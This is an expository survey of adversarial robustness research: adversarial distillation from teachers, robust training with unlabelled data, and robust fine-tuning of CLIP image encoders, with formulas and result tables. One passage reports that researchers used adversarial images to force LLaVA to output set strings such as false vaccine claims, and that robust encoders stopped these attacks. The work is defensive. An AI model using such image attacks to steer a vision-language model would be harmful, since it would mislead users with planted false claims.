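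$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big),\qquad \alpha=T_y(x')^{\beta},$$

where $T_y(x')$ is the probability that the teacher gives the true class on the attacked picture. (In Zhu and colleagues' own algorithm for this version, the teacher's term keeps its full weight and only the student's term varies.) The idea is to rely on the teacher if it is right on both the clean and the attacked picture, to rely on it partly if only the attack defeats it, and to use the student's own prediction if the teacher is wrong even on the clean picture.

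With $\beta=0.1$, the value Zhu and colleagues used, the formula still gives a wrong teacher most of the weight. A teacher that gives the true class a probability of 0.2 has $\alpha=0.2^{0.1}=0.85$. If the teacher in the example makes the same prediction on the attacked picture, the mixed label is about (0.24, 0.66, 0.10), which still favors the wrong class. A larger $\beta$ reduces the teacher's influence, and in their tests doing so raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

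A teacher can also be wrong on the clean picture but right on the attacked one, because the attack is computed against the student and can still move the teacher's prediction to the right class. Zhu and colleagues leave this out of their three cases because they assume an attack only makes a wrong prediction worse. When it happens, IAD would give a high weight to the teacher's label for the clean picture, which is wrong.

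IAD attacks the true label and changes only the outer loss, so a wrong teacher can't reverse its attack. With a ResNet-18 student and teacher on CIFAR-10, IAD reached 48.66% accuracy under AutoAttack and ARD reached 48.05% when the teacher was trained with standard adversarial training. With a TRADES teacher, IAD reached 50.17% and ARD 49.92%. IAD's clean accuracy was about a point lower than ARD's with both teachers.

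These gains disappear with stronger teachers. In Lee and Chung's experiments with 15 teachers, IAD was less robust than ARD with ten of them and 0.06 points less robust on average. This is expected from the formula, because a teacher that is nearly certain of the true class has an $\alpha$ close to 1, which makes IAD almost identical to ARD.

Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation (DGAD), a 2024 method, corrects the teacher's label instead of reducing its weight. If the teacher's most probable class is wrong, DGAD swaps its probability with that of the true class. In the example, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) becomes (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is just as soft but gives the true class the highest probability.

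DGAD makes this correction on both clean and attacked pictures. The correction on an attacked picture can only be made after the search has produced that picture, so it changes the outer loss and not the attack. A corrected clean label could also serve as a fixed attack target, and the third row of the table shows that the attack would then lower "cat" again.

Lee and Chung added the swap to their own method, described below, and it made almost no difference. Clean accuracy rose from 83.69% to 83.86%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.35% to 50.07%. However, their teacher classified over 99% of the attacked training pictures correctly, so there was very little to correct. The swap may help more with a weak teacher.

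### Robust saturation

A highly accurate teacher can still be a bad one. Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students with six teachers, ranging from another ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16. The student's robust accuracy rose with teacher size up to a WideResNet-34-10, which by their count is about 4.5 times as large as the student, and then fell. They call this robust saturation and suggest that a very large teacher is too complex for the student to learn from.

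The experiment can't show that teacher size caused the students to get worse, because the teachers' training method changed at the same point where the decline began. The four smaller teachers were trained with TRADES, while the two largest came from Gowal and colleagues.

Lee and Chung's 15 teachers give a better test. Four of them are WideResNet-28-10s of the same size, yet their RSLAD students' accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 41.08% to 49.56%. A WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters produced a student with 50.94%, while a ResNet-18 no larger than its student produced one with 45.33%. Across all 15, the student's robust accuracy correlates at about 0.1 with the teacher's size and about −0.2 with the teacher's own robust accuracy, so neither predicts it well.

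The most robust of these teachers, a WideResNet-94-16, scores 73.71% under AutoAttack. Its students score 44.55% with AdaAD and 44.42% with RSLAD, both below the 46.46% that TRADES reaches without a teacher. A less robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 that scores 56.94%, produced an RSLAD student that scores 52.21%.

### From confident labels to overfitting

Lee and Chung trace these failures to the teacher's confidence. The table shows four of their teachers, each with an RSLAD student. (The 44.07% for the WideResNet-94-16's student is from a different set of results from the 44.42% above.)

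| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Transferable samples | Adversarial variance | Fall from best to last (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% | 0.027 | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% | 0.083 | 5.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% | 0.306 | 7.01 |

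The last column measures robust overfitting under 20-step PGD. The two teachers in the lower rows are much more confident than the others on adversarial images crafted against the student.

A transferable sample is a training picture on which an attack on the student also affects the teacher in the way that an attack on the teacher would. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation found by attacking the student and $\delta_T$ the one found by attacking the teacher. The picture is transferable if

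$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

A picture is transferable if the teacher's prediction under the student's attack is at least as close to its prediction under its own attack as to its clean prediction. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.95 on the clean picture and 0.60 under its own attack. If the student's attack lowers this probability to 0.70, the teacher's prediction is 0.32 from its clean prediction and 0.02 from its prediction under its own attack, so the picture is transferable. If the student's attack lowers the probability only to 0.93, these distances are 0.004 and 0.29, so the picture is not transferable.

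Adversarial variance measures how much a student's predictions under attack depend on which pictures it trained on. Lee and Chung split the training set into random halves, train one student on each half with the same teacher, attack both students on the same test picture, and compare their predictions. If $\hat p$ is a student's prediction under attack and $\bar p$ is the normalised geometric mean over students, the expected loss splits into three parts:

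$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat p)\big]=H(y)+\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar p)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\hat p)\big].$$

These are the noise in the labels, the bias, which is the error of the average student, and the variance.

The proposed explanation starts with a teacher whose predictions barely change under the student's attacks and stay highly confident. The teacher's labels are then close to one-hot, so the student loses the steadying effect of soft labels. As a result, the student's predictions vary more with the training data, and it overfits.

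Some steps in this argument have better support than others. Lee and Chung used a good teacher, the WideResNet-70-16, for the mixing experiment described earlier. As the share of the true label grew, the student's variance rose steadily, and robust overfitting rose with it. This is good evidence that the teacher's confidence increases both, because everything else about the teacher stayed the same.

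The role of transferability is less clear. Across the 15 teachers, its correlation with the robust accuracy of RSLAD students is about 0.9. But RSLAD uses only the teacher's prediction on the clean image, so the teacher's response to the student's adversarial examples can't directly affect the student. For RSLAD at least, a low share of transferable samples seems more likely to result from the teacher's confidence than to cause the student's failure.

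Lee and Chung also trained a student by RSLAD, with the WideResNet-94-16 as teacher, for 90 epochs on all 50,000 pictures, then continued on only part of them. Its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.00% when training continued with only the 4,839 transferable pictures, 43.05% with only the other 45,161, and 44.42% with the full set. The transferable pictures clearly added more robustness per picture, but discarding the rest lowered clean accuracy from 84.28% to 80.70%.

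In another test, stronger training attacks raised both the share of transferable samples and the student's robustness, and the two had a correlation of 0.94. This is weak evidence that more transferable samples make the student more robust, because a stronger training attack tends to improve robustness anyway.

### Weighting pictures by the teacher's uncertainty

Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), the method that Lee and Chung propose, keeps every picture but gives more weight to those on which the teacher is uncertain under the student's attack:

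$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i,\qquad w_i=H\big(T(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the AdaAD loss with IGDM's gradient-matching term, and $H$ is the entropy. A teacher prediction of (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) gets a weight of 0.80, and one of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gets 0.11, so the uncertain label counts about seven times as much.

The weights change only the outer loss. SAAD's attack is the faster version of AdaAD's search described earlier.

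Lee and Chung use entropy as a proxy for transferability, because measuring transferability would require a separate attack on the teacher for every picture. They motivate this with a lower bound. If the transferability score is the left side of the inequality minus the right, and $m$ is the smallest class probability in $T(x+\delta_T)$, the score is at least $H(T(x+\delta_S))+\log m$. They note that this bound is useless when $m$ is tiny, but it can never be above zero for any $m$, because with $C$ classes the entropy is at most $\log C$ and $\log m$ is at most $-\log C$.

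The case for entropy is therefore empirical. With the WideResNet-28-10 teacher, a randomly chosen transferable picture has higher entropy than a non-transferable one about 77% of the time. Weighting by the teacher's entropy on the clean picture works less well, giving 47.85% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.35%.

The weights favour labels the teacher is uncertain about, but few of those labels were wrong. On the fifth of attacked training pictures where this teacher was least certain, it was right 97.06% of the time.

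With the WideResNet-94-16 teacher, SAAD raises the student's accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.34%, nearly 6 points above RSLAD, and both methods have a clean accuracy of about 84.3%. The fall late in training shrinks from 5.44 to 0.93 points. The SAAD-C variant adds a term for clean images, weighted most heavily where the teacher is confident, and reaches 85.54% clean accuracy and 50.14% under AutoAttack.

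Part of SAAD's lead comes from averaging the student's weights, which the other methods in the main comparison don't do. With the WideResNet-28-10 teacher, SAAD is 5.59 points more robust than AdaAD with IGDM. The lead shrinks to 2.17 points when both use weight averaging. That is still a substantial gain, and SAAD achieves it without any soft label that AdaAD with IGDM lacks.

The entropy weights matter much less when the teacher is already good. With a WideResNet-34-20 teacher whose labels are less confident, SAAD scores 52.69% and AdaAD with IGDM scores 52.55%. Plain RSLAD with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher scores 52.21%, which is also higher than SAAD's score with the much more robust WideResNet-94-16 teacher. When the teacher can be chosen, choosing a good one would help more than weighting the images.

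### Pictures that the student cannot learn

Lee and Chung's follow-up paper offers a theory of why confident labels cause overfitting. The theory begins with "robustly unlearnable" training pictures, which all 60 models of the same architecture failed on in the experiment described at the start. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, there are 5,217 of them.

A ResNet-18 can still fit the unlearnable pictures by memorising them. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of these pictures and ran standard adversarial training. The network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these pictures, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same course as with the right labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable pictures did serious harm. The network therefore seems to learn nothing useful from the unlearnable pictures, even when their labels are right.

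In the mathematical model, a picture has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and consists of several patches. One patch carries the signal, and the others are random noise. The signal patch is

$$a\,y\,u\ \text{ in a learnable picture},\qquad a\,y\,v\ \text{ in an unlearnable one},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are fixed directions at right angles and $a$ is the strength of the signal. The perturbation budget is too small to erase either signal. The student is a two-layer network whose weights have no component along $v$, so the only thing it can detect in an unlearnable picture is noise.

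Both teachers in the model are robust and very confident on learnable pictures. The "good" teacher also ignores $v$, so it gives each class a probability of 0.5 on unlearnable pictures. The "bad" teacher can use $v$, so it is confident on unlearnable pictures too. It is the better classifier and is bad only for teaching this student.

The difference appears in the gradient of the student's loss. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give the true class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's score for that class is again $p-q$. Early in training, $p$ is about 0.5 on an unlearnable picture, because the student can't detect the signal. With the good teacher, $q$ is also 0.5, so the picture has almost no effect. With the bad teacher, $q$ is almost 1, so the derivative is about −0.5 and stays large until the student raises $p$, which it can do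 only by memorising the noise.

Lee and Chung prove that, with high probability, the student learns $u$ with either teacher. With the good teacher, its robust error on new learnable pictures goes to zero. With the bad teacher, it also memorises the noise in at least one unlearnable picture, and its robust error is at least about 50%, no better than guessing. An attacker can add a pattern based on the memorised noise to a new picture and overpower the real signal. Standard adversarial training fails in the same way if the data include a few unlearnable pictures and succeeds if they include none.

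These results hold under strong conditions. The good teacher's guarantee covers only a limited training time, though this is longer than the student takes to memorise the noise with the bad teacher. More importantly, the training attack can change only the signal patch, and only along that patch's own direction, while the test attack can change the whole input. A real training attack could also exploit the memorised noise, and training would then penalise the student for relying on it. A real student may therefore fail less badly than the theorem implies.

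The training attack in this theory always uses the true label, so the theory explains the effect of using the teacher's label in the outer loss, not as an attack target. We couldn't learn much about a fixed teacher target from this model anyway. On an unlearnable picture, the attack moves the signal along $v$, which the student can't detect, so the target makes no difference. On a learnable picture, both teachers are so confident that an attack on their labels would still lower the score of the true class, as an attack on the true label does.

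Real networks behave much as the theory predicts when the perturbation budget changes. At 2/255, only 38 training pictures are unlearnable for every ResNet-18, and students of four different teachers have robust accuracies within 2 points of each other. At 8/255, 5,217 pictures are unlearnable, and the same teachers' students range from 41.85% to 55.47%. The unlearnable pictures may not account for all of this spread, because a larger budget also makes the whole task harder.

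The theory also suggests a way to choose a teacher. Lee and Chung train one network by standard adversarial training, collect the training images it gets wrong under attack, and measure the average entropy of each teacher's predictions on them. Across 19 public teachers, this entropy has a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy.

They then compared two of these teachers using five distillation methods. The teachers' average entropies on unlearnable pictures are 0.059 and 1.882, and an even spread over the ten classes would give 2.30. The table gives the students' accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training.

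| Method | Attack target | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | True label | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | True label | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | Fixed teacher | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | Moving teacher | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | Moving teacher | 43.91% | 52.73% |

The confident teacher lowers robust accuracy by 8 to 12 points with every method. ARD and IAD lose almost as much as the others even though their attacks use the true label, so the drop doesn't depend on using the teacher's label in the attack.

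Stopping training earlier would avoid about half of the gap. Averaged over the five methods, the confident teacher's students are 12.5 points behind in accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training, but only 5.8 points behind at each student's best checkpoint.

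## Training when true labels are missing

Every CIFAR-10 training picture has a true label, so the methods described so far leave it out of the attack by choice. But most pictures on the web have no label. Sometimes the original training data is also missing, and only the trained teacher remains. For a general-purpose image encoder, training on attacks that use a fixed list of class labels can damage the model's performance on everything outside the list.

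### Two targets for unlabelled pictures

Robust training needs much more data than ordinary training, and labelling is expensive. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether extra pictures help without their labels. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87% of clean test pictures correctly but only 46% under attack. It gets 13% wrong without any attack and another 41% only because the attack changes its answer. TRADES already reduces this second kind of error, called the boundary error, without using labels, so there was good reason to expect unlabelled pictures to help.

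Their method, unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), has two variants. With online targets, the attack is that of virtual adversarial training, on the student's own prediction, but with a full PGD search. With fixed targets, an ordinary classifier first learns from the labelled pictures, without attacks. Its most probable class on each unlabelled picture becomes a pseudo-label $\hat y(x)$, and the attack maximises

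$$\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat y(x),\,S(x+\delta)\big).$$

A pseudo-label is a teacher's hard label, so the attack differs from the true-label attack only on images the teacher misclassifies. The teacher is not robust to adversarial perturbations, but this matters little because the method uses only its top class for the clean image.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use pseudo-labels differently. Their robust self-training also starts with an ordinary classifier, but then trains the student with the TRADES loss, using the pseudo-label in place of the true label. The pseudo-label affects only the cross-entropy on the clean picture. The attack searches for a perturbation that changes the student's own prediction, so a wrong pseudo-label can't directly reverse the search.

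Both groups removed the labels from part of a dataset and measured how much this reduced robustness. The last two columns of the table use the same extra pictures. The rows use different attacks and budgets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The first two rows use UAT++, which combines both UAT variants.

| Source and dataset | Labelled pictures | Extra pictures | Robust, no extra pictures | Robust, extra unlabelled | Robust, extra with true labels |
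|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

The unlabelled pictures provide 94%, 91% and 96% of the gain from the same pictures with true labels. (Uesato and colleagues give 97.6% for CIFAR-10, but that appears to be the ratio of the two final accuracies.)

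Pseudo-labels usually work better than the student's own prediction alone. With many unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, fixed targets clearly outperformed online ones, but the two performed similarly on SVHN. Carmon and colleagues found that robust self-training did 3 to 6 points better than an adaptation of virtual adversarial training, which doesn't use pseudo-labels. A teacher's hard label can therefore add several points even if the attack doesn't use it.

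Whether the attack should use the pseudo-label depends on the weight update. Gowal and colleagues compared attack losses with extra data, using pseudo-labels as the "true labels" of the extra pictures. Attacking the pseudo-labels gave clearly better robustness than attacking the student's own predictions with the standard update, but not with the TRADES update.

### Why wrong pseudo-labels do little harm

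Uesato and colleagues trained teachers on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images, from 20,000 (7% error) down to 500 (48% error). Each teacher labelled 16,000 images for a student that also had 4,000 images with true labels. The student's robust accuracy hardly changed until about 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points above the best method that used only the images with true labels. Ordinary training was much more sensitive, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each extra percentage point of wrong labels.

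The unlabelled pictures seem to mainly teach the student to keep its prediction when a picture is perturbed. If the teacher labels a cat as a dog, the attack searches for a perturbation that makes the student stop predicting "dog", and the update trains the student to keep predicting it. The student learns the wrong class but also learns to resist the perturbation.

A simple model that both groups analyse shows how pictures with wrong labels can still be useful. Each picture is $x_i=y_i\mu+\epsilon_i$, where the label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\mu$ is the signal and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. A linear classifier averages the pictures after multiplying each by its pseudo-label $\hat y_i$. If a share $e$ of the $m$ pseudo-labels is wrong, the average is

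$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat y_i x_i=(1-2e)\,\mu+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat y_i\epsilon_i .$$

With enough pictures and pixel values, the noise term becomes small compared with the signal. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the signal shrinks to $0.4\mu$ but keeps its direction, which alone determines a linear classifier's answers. Carmon and colleagues prove that, given enough unlabelled pictures, the number of labels needed for moderate ordinary accuracy is also enough for high robust accuracy. Reaching the same robust accuracy with labelled pictures alone would take many more labels.

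Experiments support the same conclusion for deep networks, even though a deep network is not a linear average and can memorise wrong labels. Carmon and colleagues kept only 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 web pictures, and their model was still more robust than their baselines trained on all 50,000 labels.

### How many extra pictures help

Pictures from the web add another problem, because many belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Both groups drew on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of uncurated web search results from which CIFAR-10 was hand-picked. Uesato and colleagues kept pictures whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class and ranked them by a classifier's confidence. Carmon and colleagues trained the classifier they used for selection with an eleventh class for pictures outside the other ten.

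With 500,000 such pictures, robust self-training reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack that Carmon and colleagues tried, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES. AutoAttack later lowered robust self-training's accuracy under attack to 59.53%. Ordinary self-training on the same pictures gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra data can't replace adversarial perturbations during training.

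The next table shows how the number of added pictures affects the result. Uesato and colleagues tested with MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn and is also part of Gowal and colleagues' strong test.

| Source | Added pictures | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 52.58% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
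| Uesato and colleagues | 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |
| Gowal and colleagues | None | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |

Uesato and colleagues blame the drop at 500,000 on irrelevant pictures. Gowal and colleagues followed Carmon and colleagues' selection process and saw no such drop at that size. Adding another 500,000 pictures lowered their robust accuracy by 0.23 points, about the usual variation between runs (0.25), so the extra pictures probably added nothing. Selection and weighting can matter as much as quantity. When Gowal and colleagues chose 500,000 pictures with a different classifier, they gained 0.71 points over Carmon and colleagues' original set. Raising the share of unlabelled pictures in each batch from 50% to 70% added 0.95 points,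 but smoothing the pseudo-labels didn't help.

In the linear model, training still works when only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled pictures is relevant, but the total number required grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. A set that is half irrelevant therefore needs to be four times as large. Carmon and colleagues still found a noticeable gain in robustness in their experiments when half of the added pictures were random.

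### Distillation without the original data

When the training images are private or lost, a student can still learn from the teacher's outputs on synthetic images. *Out of Thin Air* (2023) defines transferring a teacher's robustness in this way as data-free adversarial robustness distillation. The student has no true labels, so all its information about the classes comes from the teacher.

*Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which predates AdaAD and uses a generator to search for images on which the teacher and student disagree. Without a perturbation budget, the generator produces abnormal images, and covering the possible inputs can require a great many of them.

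This search for disagreement does not in itself test robustness, because a student can agree with the teacher on every generated picture and still change its answer when an attacker perturbs one slightly. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) nevertheless reports robust students from plain distillation, without an attack or an extra penalty during the student's training. It builds synthetic pictures from an adversarially trained teacher and argues that they stand in for the perturbed pictures the teacher learned from. This result may not carry over to other settings, since Melis and colleagues' student had almost no robustness after matching a robust teacher on real clean pictures.

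Average robustness can also hide large differences between classes. *FERD* (2025) found that students trained on equal numbers of artificial pictures per class were much less robust on some classes than on others. Its method generates more pictures for the less robust classes, which raised a MobileNetV2's AutoAttack accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class by 6.4%.

### Attacking an image encoder

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn pictures and texts into vectors called embeddings. Training on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts brought the embeddings of matching pairs close together. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so to classify a picture, a user writes a text such as "a photo of a cat" for each class. The program then picks the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's. This is called zero-shot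 classification because the model needs no training examples of those classes.

Standard adversarial training destroys this ability. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey, attributes the damage to a broken match between pictures and texts. TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, therefore attacks that match. With $\phi$ for the image encoder, $\psi$ for the text encoder, $t_k$ for the text of class $k$ and $\tau$ for a temperature, its attack maximises

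$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)} .$$

This loss is cross-entropy with the true label $y$, using cosine similarities as logits. The update then adjusts only the image encoder to lower the same loss, normally on ImageNet.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two faults in this loss. The loss uses only the texts of the ImageNet classes, so training can distort how pictures match any other text. It also ignores the length of the picture's embedding, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, feed the full embedding into a language model, so a change in its length can make their answers worse.

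Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy $\phi_0$ of the original encoder, and its attack maximises

$$\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The update lowers this distance. Like RSLAD, FARE has a fixed teacher target, but the target is an embedding instead of a list of class probabilities. Training starts from $\phi=\phi_0$, so the gradient at the clean picture is zero at first, and the search needs a random start, as in TRADES.

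The teacher here has no robustness at all, which a fixed target can tolerate but a moving one, $\phi_0(x+\delta)$, could not.

A small distance also protects the match with every possible text. For any text $t$, Schlarmann and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2 .$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is at distance 1 from it, no similarity can change by more than 0.2. The inequality holds for any two vectors, so it also applies when $\phi(x+\delta)$ replaces $\phi(x)$. A change within this limit can still alter the answer if two texts match the picture almost equally well.

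### TeCoA and FARE compared

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet for two epochs with ten PGD steps, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. This takes about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They tested the encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. They also tested them inside LLaVA, an open vision-language model, without retraining its language model. In the table, "other" is the average accuracy over the 13 datasets, and the LLaVA columns show the average scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks.

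| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | Other, clean | Other, 2/255 | Other, 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 55.2 | 24.0 |
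| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 65.0 | 26.3 |

TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about 7 points higher at the same training budget, while the robust results are mixed. The fairest comparison is between FARE trained at 4/255 and TeCoA trained at 2/255, because their clean accuracies on the other datasets are within about a point. FARE is then 2.3 points more robust against attacks at 2/255 and 5.4 points more robust at 4/255. Its advantage is larger in LLaVA. The two methods also update the model differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of the attack used in training.

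Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to force LLaVA to output exact strings, such as false claims about vaccines or a link to a website. They used 25 pictures for each of six strings and 10,000 attack steps per picture. With the original CLIP encoder, every attack succeeded, even at 2/255. With FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255, none succeeded at either budget. But LLaVA wrote better captions with FARE than with TeCoA, and described fewer objects that weren't in the picture. On a hallucination test, the original encoder scored 84.5, FARE at 4/255 scored 76.3, and TeCoA scored 72.2.

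### Harmful and harmless changes

FARE's attack has no way to know whether a change in the embedding matters. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, the text "cat" is at $(1,0,0)$, "dog" is at $(0,1,0)$, and a clean picture of a cat is at $(0.8,0.6,0)$. The attack can reach two points:

| Point | Squared distance from the clean picture | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
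| A, (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B, (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

FARE chooses B, where the answer is still "cat", and misses the adversarial example at A. TeCoA, given these two classes, chooses A. But B could still cause errors in other tasks. If the text "grass" is at $(0,0,1)$, its similarity to the picture rises from 0 to 0.45 at B, which could put grass into a caption. TeCoA's attack would miss that unless "grass" were one of its classes.

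Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, put this difference into a formula. Let $\Delta$ be the change from the original embedding, with all embeddings scaled to length 1. Matching embeddings penalises $\|\Delta\|^2$, which treats every direction alike. Matching the original model's probabilities $q_i$ over a list of texts with embeddings $s_i$ gives a penalty of approximately

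$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}q_iq_j\big((s_i-s_j)^{\top}\Delta\big)^2 .$$

This is half the variance of the logit changes, as with the own-prediction target. The changes contribute only when they differ between two listed texts, and they contribute most when the original model assigns both texts high probability.

Their measurements confirm that how far embeddings move under attack is a poor guide to how many correct answers a model loses. Under attack, FARE's embeddings stayed closest to the original clean ones, at an average squared distance of 0.194, but FARE kept only 39.7% of the original model's correct answers. Another method, AGFT, kept 45.0%, although its average squared distance was much larger, at 0.613.

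A label-free attack also inherits the teacher's mistakes. The original CLIP encoder misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet's clean test images, and nothing in FARE's loss corrects them. TeCoA's true labels can correct these mistakes, and training with them at a perturbation size of 2/255 raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2%.

### The successors of TeCoA and FARE

Most later methods are meant to combine TeCoA's focus on classes with FARE's protection of the original encoder. PMG-AFT adds a loss term to TeCoA that keeps the predictions close to the original model's. TGA-ZSR, from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (2024), preserves the original model's attention to the parts of the image relevant to a given text. QT-AFT, from *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), combines embedding matching with detailed captions. *AGFT* (2026) replaces the class labels with the original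 CLIP's soft predictions.

TRAG, which Cui and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses both a label and a teacher in its attack. The attack searches for a perturbation that maximises the TeCoA loss plus 15 times a penalty $\Delta^{\top}M_x\Delta$, and the training update lowers the same sum. The matrix $M_x$ sets which directions the penalty weights most for picture $x$. To build it, Cui and colleagues measure how the text embedding of each ImageNet class name moves when its words change slightly, and give most weight to the class names that best match the picture.

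The table gives their comparison of all seven methods at 2/255. The classification scores and training times are for a small CLIP encoder, with the scores averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The caption columns are for a larger encoder inside LLaVA and show CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, on COCO.

| Method | Classification, clean | Classification, robust | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Training time (hours) |
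|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.20% | 26.33% | 101.94 | 40.41 | 4.08 |
| FARE | 57.09% | 29.34% | 115.67 | 70.05 | 3.02 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.08% | 31.99% | 93.12 | 35.78 | 6.15 |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.57% | 29.32% | 100.14 | 42.12 | 7.43 |
| QT-AFT | 56.07% | 29.86% | 117.91 | 71.31 | 3.32 |
| AGFT | 56.35% | 33.60% | 102.91 | 38.43 | 4.57 |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% | 116.15 | 73.47 | 4.11 |

TRAG leads in both classification columns and in captioning under attack. The same group developed TRAG and AGFT, so its methods take the top two places for robust classification. The average includes ImageNet, which supplied the training images. Without ImageNet, TRAG's lead over AGFT in robust accuracy falls from 1.49 to 1.01 points.

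The methods rank quite differently in the caption columns. AGFT is second in robust classification, but under attack its captions score below even TeCoA's. Caption scores are above 70 for the three methods that keep the embedding itself close to the original, and below 43 for the other four. For an encoder that will be used in a vision-language model, keeping the embedding close to the original seems to matter more than whether the class labels are hard or soft.

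TRAG's special matrix accounts for little of its lead over FARE. Cui and colleagues replaced the matrix with a penalty that treats all directions equally and kept the rest of their training pipeline. This version reached 58.69% clean accuracy and 34.44% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 5.10 points higher than FARE's, and using the matrix adds only another 0.65 points. Most of the gain probably comes from adding the class labels, though differences in training length and other settings may contribute.

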